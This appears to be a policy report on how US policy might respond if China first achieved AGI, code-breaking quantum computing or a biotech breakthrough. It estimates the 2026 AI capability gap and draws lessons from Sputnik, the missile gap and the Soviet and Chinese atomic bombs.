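# If China Makes the Breakthrough First: AI, Codebreaking, Biotechnology and the US Response

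## The question, the terms and where the two countries stand

The United States and China compete in artificial intelligence (AI), quantum computing and biotechnology, and American companies and laboratories have led for most of these fields' history. But China might be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. It might be the first to break the encryption in common use, or a Chinese laboratory might make a major medical or biotechnological advance that nobody elsewhere can match for some time. How would US policy change in each case, and would the change push the two countries into wider economic separation and confrontation?

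The question matters because American officials mostly plan on having a lead, and policies built to protect a lead give little guidance on what to do after losing it. "We are leading China by a lot," President Trump says of AI in a clip that opens the June 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the subject in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). There is no agreed test for AGI, and the commission set the bar higher than most, defining it as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission's later paper *Two Loops* (2026) describes a contest that will shape the global balance of power for decades.

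### Terms and four questions

A technological surprise is a rival's advance that a government did not expect, or expected to come much later. It can result from secrecy or from inattention. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published its methods in papers before its R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025. In ChinaFile's June 2025 online discussion *Is China About to Produce the Next ‘Sputnik Moment’?*, one contributor called the episode an "attention failure".

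First-mover advantage is a lasting gain in power that comes from having a technology before a rival does. The main difficulty is judging whether a gain would last. If the United States could copy a Chinese advance within six months, China's gain might be small. But even a lead that short would matter a lot if China could use it to do something irreversible, such as reading years of stored secret messages.

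Decoupling is the deliberate reduction of trade, investment, research and technology ties between two countries. It comes in degrees, and the United States and China have already begun it. In a Hoover Institution conversation, Lingling Wei, chief China correspondent of the *Wall Street Journal*, described relations at the start of 2026 as a "tactical pause" during which both governments continue to pursue strategic decoupling. A Chinese breakthrough would therefore speed up or redirect that separation.

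Four questions make it possible to compare past shocks with imagined ones:

1. What did Washington learn, and when?
2. What usable advantage did the advance give the rival?
3. Which of four responses followed: build up at home, cut ties, disrupt the rival's programme, or negotiate?
4. How long did the responses last?

Building up means funding research, schools, factories and new agencies. Cutting ties includes export controls (legal limits on selling or transferring listed goods, software or knowledge abroad) and curbs on investment and visiting researchers. Disruption ranges from sabotage and cyberattack to preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later rather than to answer an imminent threat. Negotiation can cover the technology itself or a wider bargain. Governments usually do several of these at once. The report includes the fourth question because a panic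 that fades within a year and a reform that lasts for decades can look much the same in the first month.

### The measured gap in AI

Analysts give the AI gap either in months or in per cent. To measure it in months, they need a common scale, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. They then find when an American model first matched the score of the best Chinese model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, calls the time since then the backward-looking gap. A forward-looking gap would be the time China still needs to reach today's best score, and estimating it requires guesses about future chips, talent and speed of progress. Published figures are typically backward-looking, and they change in jumps because companies release models only every few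 weeks or months.

On Epoch's index every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. That comparison from Epoch AI runs only to December 2025. For 2026 the estimates spread out:

- CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind.
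- Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a fair proxy.
- Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for open models, against six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

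In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and opinion split. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and thought it did better on benchmarks than in practical use. By late November, the trade press was worried about China losing ground. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility of a nine-month lag and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities.

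The percentages make the race look closer. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best models at 2.7% in the spring of 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The state newspaper's report *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. Later that month, Park Jong-jin's Korean news report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격* (2026) said Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points below the best American model. These figures do not form a single series. The 2.7% for April and the 9% for May come from different scales, and a few points can reflect a large difference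 in ability when the leading models are all near the top of a test.

Measuring the gap in months is therefore the better guide, and about four to eight months seems right as an overall figure for 2026. The gap varies a lot by task, however. In June, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding (programming in which the model works through a task by itself), so a Chinese model has already been first at something commercially important. But a joint test by the British and American governments found another Chinese model, Kimi K3, significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

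A lag measured in months depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Epoch's four-month lag for open models corresponds to eight points on its index, or about two points a month. If the leading models started to gain four points a month, the same eight-point gap would be a lag of only two months, although the Chinese models would be just as far behind in ability. CAISI's comparison, like most, also covers only publicly released models. A laboratory in either country could be well ahead of its last release, and a surprise would most likely come from an unreleased model.

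### Quantum computing and biotechnology

The quantum balance is much harder to quantify. The advance that would matter most to Washington is a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, a machine large and reliable enough to break public-key encryption. Most internet security relies on this encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. The available measures track research activity. The Portulans Institute's *China's Critical Technology Surge* (2025) reports very rapid growth in Chinese quantum patent filings since 2019, and progress in "radical novelties", patents with no precedent that others later replicated at least five times. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute tracks high-impact research in 64 technologies. An article from the business school CKGSB describes China as dominant in most of them in 2023, and The Express Tribune cites a later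 count in which China leads in 57 and the United States in seven. A total across 64 fields is weak evidence about quantum computing. Papers and patents also don't show how close anyone is to a code-breaking machine, and a government would have every reason to keep that secret, so confidence that either country leads should be low.

China is a strong competitor in biotechnology, though again no single index settles who is ahead. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025*, a review of the industrial plan of that name, found that China had met most of its targets for biopharmaceuticals and advanced medical devices, but this does not show that it has overtaken the United States. The technology analyst Rui Ma gave more direct evidence of China's strength in the ChinaFile discussion, saying that China has become a global leader in clinical trials and now exports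 more original biotech intellectual property than it imports. In the same discussion, Abigail Coplin, a scholar of Chinese biotechnology, noted that research funded by the National Institutes of Health contributed to 99% of the new drugs approved between 2010 and 2019. That figure reflects past performance, and Coplin thought the United States was squandering its advantages. A US national commission on biotechnology calls superiority in the field "an imperative", so a Chinese breakthrough would be a setback to an American priority.

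### One race or several

All of this assumes that the two governments want the same thing, which some specialists deny. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, not AGI, and so Chinese companies are competing in several races at once.

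Chinese developers reduce the computing power their AI models need by activating only part of a model for each piece of text and by storing its numbers less precisely. They also give away many of their best models, and Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. In robotics, the manufacturer Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Beijing also wants a chip supply that does not depend on the United States. Domestic AI chips took nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, where Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023.

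This is partly out of necessity. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage if computing power and the race to AGI were all that mattered.

Gregory Kulacki makes a related case in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, and complains that talk of competition has made cooperation with China unthinkable to many in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* looks at who spread that talk. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and both won lucrative defence contracts.

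A story that is good for business can still be true. Chan himself notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI. A company with enough chips and good enough methods might get there whatever Beijing's planners intended, and cheap, efficient models would help. The "several races" view is therefore more useful for judging what the Chinese government would do with a breakthrough than whether a Chinese company could make one.

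"First" could mean different things in Beijing and Washington. Chinese leaders might think they have won because Chinese robots fill the world's factories and Chinese models run on the world's servers, while American officials, looking at benchmarks, still think the United States is ahead. If a Chinese laboratory announced AGI, it might surprise Beijing almost as much as Washington.

### Guesses about the next shock

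ChinaFile asked its contributors which Chinese advance would be the next "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Few named a laboratory discovery. Lizzi C. Lee, who writes on the Chinese economy, pointed to small nuclear reactors and imagined a frontier AI model trained entirely on Huawei chips in a nuclear-powered inland data centre. China then had 30 reactors under construction, nearly half the world total. Another contributor thought the shock had already come with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a cluster of AI chips that makes up for weaker components by using more electricity, which China has plenty of.

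The car-industry analyst Michael Dunne expected it to happen at American car dealerships. The US duty was 147.5% on new Chinese electric cars but 25% on used cars from Mexico, and Dunne predicted that American dealers would use the cheaper route. Coplin suggested it might come in biotechnology, perhaps as a gene-editing treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a new cancer drug or drought-resistant seeds. Chinese researchers have easier access to large, systematic sets of genetic data, and the state treats such data as a national resource.

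Ma would have guessed biotech or energy but doubted that any one product would cause the shock. Ma thought it more likely to come from the realisation that China was making progress in many advanced fields at once. This is the most plausible of the predictions, but it is awkward for policy. A government can hold hearings the month after a satellite launch, whereas gradual progress gives officials no particular day on which to change course, and years may pass before they react.

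The most sceptical contribution, probably by Dan Wang of Stanford's Hoover History Lab, questioned whether Americans would react at all. Prominent figures had already declared a Sputnik moment over high-speed rail in 2011, 5G mobile networks in 2019, hypersonic missiles in 2021 and DeepSeek in 2025. Each declaration weakened the term a little, and the federal money that followed never matched the alarm. After Sputnik itself in 1957, Washington had responded with a wave of science funding and changes to the schools.

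## Sputnik, 1957: how a rival's satellite changed US policy

The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit on 4 October 1957. Sputnik was a metal sphere, 22 inches across and weighing 184 pounds, that carried a radio transmitter and no weapon. Within a year the US government had set up two agencies, begun large-scale federal aid to education and more than doubled the budget of its main funder of basic science. Some of these measures were in preparation before the launch, and some of the fear behind them was mistaken, but Americans still treat the episode as the model for how a country should react to falling behind.

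### What Washington knew beforehand

US intelligence agencies judged in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 they concluded that it could happen that same year. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), written for the CIA's in-house journal, traces these warnings and finds that the agency's director, Allen Dulles, had briefed President Eisenhower and the National Security Council several times. The declassified estimates therefore don't support the usual account, also given by one contributor to the ChinaFile discussion, that the shock of 1957 was partly due to an intelligence failure.

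The Soviets announced a satellite programme in the summer of 1955, shortly after the Americans announced theirs. In the summer of 1957, a scientist told the Soviet press that the launch would come "in the next few months". As with DeepSeek decades later, much of the information was public, but few people had paid attention to it.

The analysts did not know when the satellite would launch. In July 1957 Dulles told the Pentagon that the evidence was too thin even for a statement of probability about the timing. On 30 September the CIA circulated a Soviet scientist's remark that the satellite was still undergoing tests, and Sputnik flew four days later. Intelligence officers distinguish strategic warning, that a rival can do something and may well do it, from tactical warning of when it will happen. Eisenhower had nearly two years of strategic warning but almost no tactical warning.

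A CIA journal has an interest in clearing the CIA. In Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017), the intelligence historian Vince Houghton was "somewhat skeptical" of the agency's version and pointed out that such documents sometimes serve to protect their authors. But the estimates date from before the launch, so nobody can have invented them afterwards as an excuse.

Eisenhower had also been warned about the damage to American prestige. A National Security Council paper of May 1955, which he approved, predicted that the first country in orbit would gain considerable prestige. Nelson Rockefeller, then a presidential aide, called the competition "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower nevertheless chose the Navy's Vanguard, a new rocket that would not be ready before 1958, over an Army proposal that promised a launch a year earlier. He did not want satellite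 work to slow the military missiles or expose their technology. He also hoped that a scientific satellite would establish the right to fly over other countries in space, which would later protect American spy satellites.

The US Army could probably have launched a satellite before the Soviets did. In *Eisenhower for Our Time*, the historian Steven Wagner describes a test in September 1956 in which an Army rocket climbed 682 miles, high enough to release a satellite. The Army's chief designer, Wernher von Braun, had orders not to put one on board. The Soviet lead in space therefore resulted partly from an American decision about priorities, and few Americans knew about that decision when they judged what the lead meant.

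### How a satellite became a crisis

On 9 October Eisenhower told 245 reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". According to NASA's history of the period, he also dismissed it as "one small ball in the air". He had good reasons to be calm. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet since 1956, and the pictures showed no preparations to deploy long-range missiles. The Soviets were at most a few months ahead in developing an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Their warheads were still too big for the nose cone and their guidance was poor, while the United States had a large bomber force.

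Eisenhower talked about the bombers in a speech that November, but he could not explain how he knew the Soviet missiles were not ready without revealing the U-2. Dulles advised him to disclose it, and he refused. The public had only his word that the missiles were not ready, while a Soviet satellite passed overhead every hour and a half.

Senator Stuart Symington called Sputnik proof of growing communist superiority in missiles and blamed Eisenhower's budget cuts. Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, declared that the Soviets had "the ultimate weapon". Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened hearings on 25 November. Symington and Johnson both hoped to win the Democratic presidential nomination in 1960. The armed services had their own interests. On the night of the launch, von Braun begged the incoming defence secretary to let the Army go ahead and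 promised a satellite in 60 days. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski, whom Wagner quotes, argues that "elite voices" in politics and the press created the crisis, and that defence companies and scientists joined in because they saw a chance to get more government money.

Three more events that autumn made Eisenhower's position worse. On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik II, which weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog. Four days later the National Security Council discussed the Gaither Report, by a committee that Eisenhower had appointed in April to study fallout shelters. The committee had gone well beyond that brief. It wanted to raise the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600, and its most urgent proposals would have added $3–5 billion a year to defence spending for five years. The report leaked in December. On 6 December the first Vanguard rocket to attempt an orbit rose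 four feet and exploded in front of television cameras.

Opinion polls show less panic than the headlines. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed them a year later at a meeting recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). In one national survey, 13% thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. Gallup found that the launch had surprised only about half of Americans. In Minnesota, 65% believed the United States could put up its own satellite within 30 days, so some of the calm came from not knowing much about rockets. Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, it occurred in Washington.

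Other polls found more worry. American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* (2017) cites Gallup findings that half of Americans soon believed the Soviets were ahead in missiles, and that by early 1958 more than a third thought Soviet rockets could destroy most American cities within hours. The two sets of results are compatible, because people could be calm about a satellite and still worry about missiles, and by early 1958 they had heard months of warnings from politicians. Eisenhower's approval rating fell from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November by Wagner's account, and to 50% by American Heritage's, but the country was also arguing over school desegregation in Little Rock and sliding into recession. Members of Congress probably overestimated public alarm in October, and may then have helped to create it.

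The Soviets gained mainly prestige. Within two weeks of the launch, the U.S. Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) reported that America's standing had suffered severely and that its allies were worried about the military balance. Gallup found US prestige down in six of seven foreign cities, according to The Globalist's *America and Sputnik*. The damage to US prestige outlasted the Soviets' technical lead. The Army launched the first American satellite at the end of January 1958, and by the end of 1960 the United States had launched 31. Yet in 1961 Americans were still evenly split, at 38% each, on which country was ahead in space, according to Gallup's *Building Faith in Space Exploration*.

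### The measures, and what had been planned already

The main changes came within twelve months:

- **November 1957.** Eisenhower appointed James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser, moved an advisory committee of scientists into the White House and created a post in the Pentagon to direct all missile development.
- **Winter 1957–58.** The administration added about $2 billion to the defence budget. Eisenhower thought the increase unnecessary, and partly offset it by cutting money for hospitals and urban development.
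- **7 February 1958.** The defence secretary founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency, today's DARPA, to work on space technology, missile defence and solid rocket fuel, according to DARPA's *ARPA Is Born*.
- **1 July 1958.** A new fiscal year began in which the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for basic research, had $134 million to spend. Congress had more than doubled its appropriation, as NSF's own history notes.
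- **29 July 1958.** Eisenhower signed the law that created the civilian space agency NASA, an anniversary marked in the Observer-Reporter's *President Eisenhower signed bill creating NASA*.
- **September 1958.** The National Defense Education Act became law. In its first year of operation the government distributed $30.5 million for student loans to 1,201 colleges and universities and awarded 1,000 graduate fellowships, by NSF's count. Fewer than half of the fellowships were in biology, the physical sciences or mathematics, and the act also paid for the teaching of foreign languages.

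Some of these changes had been proposed before Sputnik, and the education law is the clearest example. The Senate had passed federal aid to schools in three earlier Congresses, but the House had let it die each time, according to a Senate history reproduced in STS Infrastructures' *Sputnik Spurs Passage of National Defense Education Act*. Eisenhower and his education secretary had already decided to try a mathematics and science programme instead. Carl Elliott, the bill's sponsor in the House, was away holding hearings on education when the satellite went up. He told colleagues, "This is our chance to do something," according to WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*. A Senate clerk then suggested presenting the bill as a defence measure, and its sponsors put "defense" in the title, the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center explains. Without Sputnik, Congress might have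 passed a smaller bill or none at all.

Missile spending had climbed from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, before anyone outside the government was worried about a gap. The Air Force was already developing a reconnaissance satellite. The National Science Foundation's budget was also rising fast. By its own figures, it grew from $16.0 million in fiscal 1956 to $38.6 million in fiscal 1957, which ended three months before the launch, then to $49.5 million in 1958 and $132.9 million in 1959. The budget had therefore more than doubled before Sputnik, and it more than doubled again afterward. The second increase was about four times as large in dollars, and it is fair to credit Sputnik with much of the difference.

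Sputnik played a larger part in the creation of the two new agencies and the post of White House science adviser. Research spending across the government doubled in four years, according to *Federal Funding of Scientific Research* by The Science Coalition. The coalition gives Sputnik most of the credit, but it lobbies for such spending.

These changes lasted. ARPA and NASA still exist, and NSF's budget kept growing until it reached $500.3 million in 1968. Adjusted for inflation, the budget then fell and did not pass its 1968 level until 1985, but its lowest point in between was still about eight times its 1957 level.

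### The missile gap

The rocket that carried Sputnik was also the first Soviet ICBM, which American analysts called the SS-6. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of these missiles and the United States very few. Greg Thielmann writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that in late 1957 the CIA expected the Soviets to have 100 by 1960, while Air Force intelligence expected 500.

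Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history that was once secret, set the forecasts that the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 beside the number of launchers that analysts later established:

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
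| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. Thielmann counts two deployed missiles at the end of 1960, which would make the error even larger.

The mistake began with uneven evidence. Analysts could observe Soviet test flights and knew a good deal about the missile's range and warhead, but the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* acknowledges that they had only fragmentary information on production and deployment. Because the Soviets kept testing the SS-6, analysts inferred that they intended to deploy it widely. In fact, Moscow had decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller successor. The SS-6 worked well as a space rocket, but it was an awkward weapon because it was huge and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long.

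The forecasts also confused what the Soviets could build with what they would build. The low figures assumed one missile factory and the high figures assumed two. When the defence secretary told Congress in January 1960 that the new numbers were based on probable Soviet intentions, senators suspected the administration of changing the method to make the gap disappear.

Some CIA analysts saw reason to doubt the Soviet missile buildup. Judging by American experience, they calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require as many as 500,000 construction workers, and they could find no trace of such an effort. By April 1960 a working group had checked about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Air Force officers concluded instead that the spies must be missing the evidence. They had some grounds for this, because the U-2 had not covered large parts of the country.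 But they were treating missing evidence as support for their theory, which made it very hard to disprove, and the Air Force stood to gain from a bigger threat.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, bragged that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and in 1959 CIA analysts accepted his claim of mass production as fact. Khrushchev later told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

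Better evidence settled the question of the missile gap. From August 1960 American satellites photographed the Soviet Union, and in 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the gap was a hoax. That September the US intelligence agencies issued *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which cut the estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force still argued for about 50. The document also estimated that the Soviet Union had 250–300 medium-range launchers, most of them within reach of Europe, so America's allies had more to fear from Soviet missiles than Americans did. The United States had had a working ICBM since September 1959 and had never trailed the Soviet Union in the number deployed.

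By then the error had done damage. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was on his way to photograph suspected missile sites. Parkinson and Potter trace that flight directly to the missile-gap dispute. The loss ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. John F. Kennedy ran for president that autumn on the claim that the Soviets would lead in missiles in the early 1960s. The error's effect on spending is harder to isolate because the fear of a gap, Sputnik and the Gaither Report all pushed up the same budgets.

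### Ties and talks with Moscow

Of the four possible responses, Washington relied overwhelmingly on building up at home. It had few economic ties with the Soviet Union to cut. Even in 1971, two-way trade was only $220 million, according to JTA's *Jackson-Vanik Measure Failed to Put Dent in U.S.-Soviet Trade*. Soviet trade with the non-communist world as a whole, however, grew by about $1 billion in 1957, according to the CIA's *Soviet Foreign Trade in 1957* (1958). The United States spied on the Soviet rocket programme but made no known attempt to stop it. Some American officials had earlier considered using force over the Soviet atomic bomb, and some later considered it over China's.

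Negotiation continued alongside the build-up. In January 1958, less than four months after the launch, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on scientific, educational and cultural exchanges. That October, they and Britain opened talks in Geneva on ending nuclear tests, and in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. Sputnik did not cause these agreements, but they were reached despite the alarm over it.

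Eisenhower found something useful in the launch. No country had protested when Sputnik crossed its territory, and a Pentagon official told him that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing freedom of passage in space. American spy satellites would depend on that principle.

### "Sputnik moments" since 2011

A contributor to ChinaFile noted that President Obama, Senator Mark Warner, General Mark Milley and the investor Marc Andreessen are among the Americans who have declared a "Sputnik moment" over Chinese technology. Senator Chuck Schumer repeated the phrase on the Senate floor in January 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By August 2026, *Forget DeepSeek. China’s real ‘Sputnik moment’ is happening on campus* (Osmonbekov, 2026) had applied it to Chinese universities' inventions and patents.

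US science funding has not risen in response to China as it did after Sputnik. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 was the largest American law of this period aimed at technological competition with China, and it paid for chip factories. It also authorised $20 billion over five years for the National Science Foundation's technology directorate, but Congress did not follow through with the funding, R&D World reported, and the foundation's overall budget fell 5% in a year to $9.06 billion. In the first full fiscal year after Sputnik, that budget rose 168%.

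That comparison is a little unfair. Adding 168% in 1959 cost $83 million, and a similar percentage today would cost about $15 billion. Sputnik also came at an unusually good time for advocates of more spending. It happened on a single day, education bills were already in preparation, and the opposition party controlled Congress and had presidential candidates looking for an issue. A sudden Chinese breakthrough could recreate some of those conditions, unlike a slow accumulation of patents and railway lines.

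The larger difference is in economic ties. People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejects the comparison for Chinese technology and blames Sputnik-era thinking for wider technological decoupling. But the two blocs were largely separate before 1957, so the United States had few ways to respond except spending. The United States and China now trade hundreds of billions of dollars in goods a year, and their scientists and companies have worked together for decades. In a 2018 survey quoted by ChinaFile, more than 90% of Chinese biotechnology firms had a founder, chief executive or chief scientist who had trained in the United States or worked for a major global company. A president can now respond quickly by restricting chips, investment or visas, often without asking Congress for money. The same level of alarm could therefore lead to more separation and less spending than it did in 1957.

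Such restrictions may be less effective than they seem. Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2026) found in *Chinese Sputnik Moments?* that fewer than one in ten Chinese patents in technologies the Pentagon considers critical involved an inventor with American training or experience. A ChinaFile contributor argued that the first Trump administration's export controls had set off a "Sputnik decade" in China. When Washington showed that it could cripple companies such as the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, other Chinese firms began to build up domestic suppliers.

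## The Soviet bomb of 1949 and the Chinese bomb of 1964: when Washington considered force

Unlike Sputnik, the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 and the Chinese one of 1964 were weapons, and both times some American officials wanted to attack before the rival could build more. Presidents Truman and Johnson decided against it. The Chinese case is the better guide to a future Chinese breakthrough, because Washington knew the test was coming and spent more than a year and a half studying how to prevent it.

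### 1949: a bomb four years early

The Soviet Union secretly exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 in north-eastern Kazakhstan. Five days later an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive traces on its filters. This set off alert 112 from the Air Force's detection network, which had been running routinely only since about that spring. The previous 111 alerts had all had natural causes, such as earthquakes. Burr, an analyst at the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records, describes how American scientists checked this one (Burr, 2009). More planes collected air samples, the British sent up their own, and the Navy analysed rainwater from Alaska and Washington, D.C. The debris showed that the bomb had used plutonium and had gone off between 27 and 30 August. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. This probably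 astonished Stalin, who had wanted to keep it secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their own programme.

The CIA had estimated that the Soviets would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953 and called mid-1950 a remote possibility. Its analysts repeated the 1953 date three days before Truman announced that the Soviets had already tested one. "I don't think we were taken by surprise," the agency's director told a congressional committee, arguing that the error was only a few months. The committee's chairman then read out the 1953 estimate. CIA officers had obtained detailed reports on a product, made at a factory in eastern Germany, that the Soviets needed to refine uranium, but the analysts who wrote the estimates did not take those reports into account. No one in Washington knew how much Soviet spies had learned from the American bomb project, and what they learned saved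 the Soviets a year or two.

The bomb was of little military use at first, because the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953. But Burr believes it emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950. If he is right, the breakthrough changed Soviet behaviour before it added much to Soviet military power.

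On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, although the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, had opposed a crash programme. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear device nine months later. Truman also asked the State and Defense Departments to review American strategy in light of the Soviet bomb. Paul Nitze of the State Department wrote most of the resulting report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950). Secretary of State Dean Acheson said its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* takes its title from that remark.

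Nitze's team expected the Soviets to be capable of a massive surprise atomic attack within four or five years. They compared four courses for the United States: carry on as before, withdraw into isolation, go to war, or build up much faster. They recommended the last. NSC 68 treated negotiation as a way to win public support for the build-up and to record whatever gains it produced, so negotiation was not one of the four courses.

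Some senior American officials advocated war with the Soviet Union. In August 1950 the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. A week later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

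Nitze's team thought that American atomic bombs could deliver a powerful blow but would not make Moscow surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Their paper therefore concluded that the United States should try to change the world "by means short of war".

According to *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, in the same magazine, Truman had not yet approved the paper when the Korean War began. US defence spending then rose from about $14 billion in fiscal 1950 to about $53 billion in fiscal 1953. The Soviet bomb prompted the plan for rearmament, but Congress funded it because of the Korean War, and without that war the increase would probably have been much smaller. Annual defence spending never again fell below $40 billion. Washington was already restricting exports to the Soviet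 bloc before the Soviet test, so it had few ties left to cut.

### What Washington knew about China

Mao Zedong decided to build a bomb in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. The Soviet Union helped at first, but the arrangement began to collapse in 1959, before Moscow had delivered the promised sample bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) is the main account of the American reaction. According to one adviser, President Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA that the president would find a nuclear China "intolerable".

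American satellites and U-2s flown by Taiwanese pilots photographed the main Chinese sites, but analysts misread the pictures. Every earlier nuclear power had used plutonium in its first test, so the analysts looked for a plutonium reactor. In March 1963 they thought they had found one at Baotou, in northern China, because the plant resembled a French reactor, but it made a uranium compound. They correctly identified a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou but thought it was far from complete. By mid-January 1964 it had produced uranium fit for a bomb.

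In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur, in China's western desert. The CIA accepted that the site could be ready within two months but still predicted no test before the end of the year, because it thought China would not have enough plutonium. But an agent reported that the Chinese premier had told Mali's leader to expect a test in October, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, said in September that one could come at almost any time. On 15 October, the day before China tested its bomb, the CIA changed its mind and said that a test could happen at any time, and in any case within six to eight months.

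As late as 17 October 1964, CIA director John McCone mistakenly told the National Security Council that the Lanzhou enrichment plant would not operate for another two or three years (McCone 1964, *Memorandum for the Record*). Within days, radioactive debris showed that the bomb had contained uranium, not plutonium. Kennedy and his planners had discussed sabotaging Baotou, but a successful raid there would have left the Lanzhou plant standing.

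### The options

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to put pressure on China, including propaganda, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear strike on a single target. But General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, called open military force "unrealistic". He warned that China might sign a test-ban treaty under attack and later break it, and that it might well retaliate. He thought Soviet approval would make success more likely.

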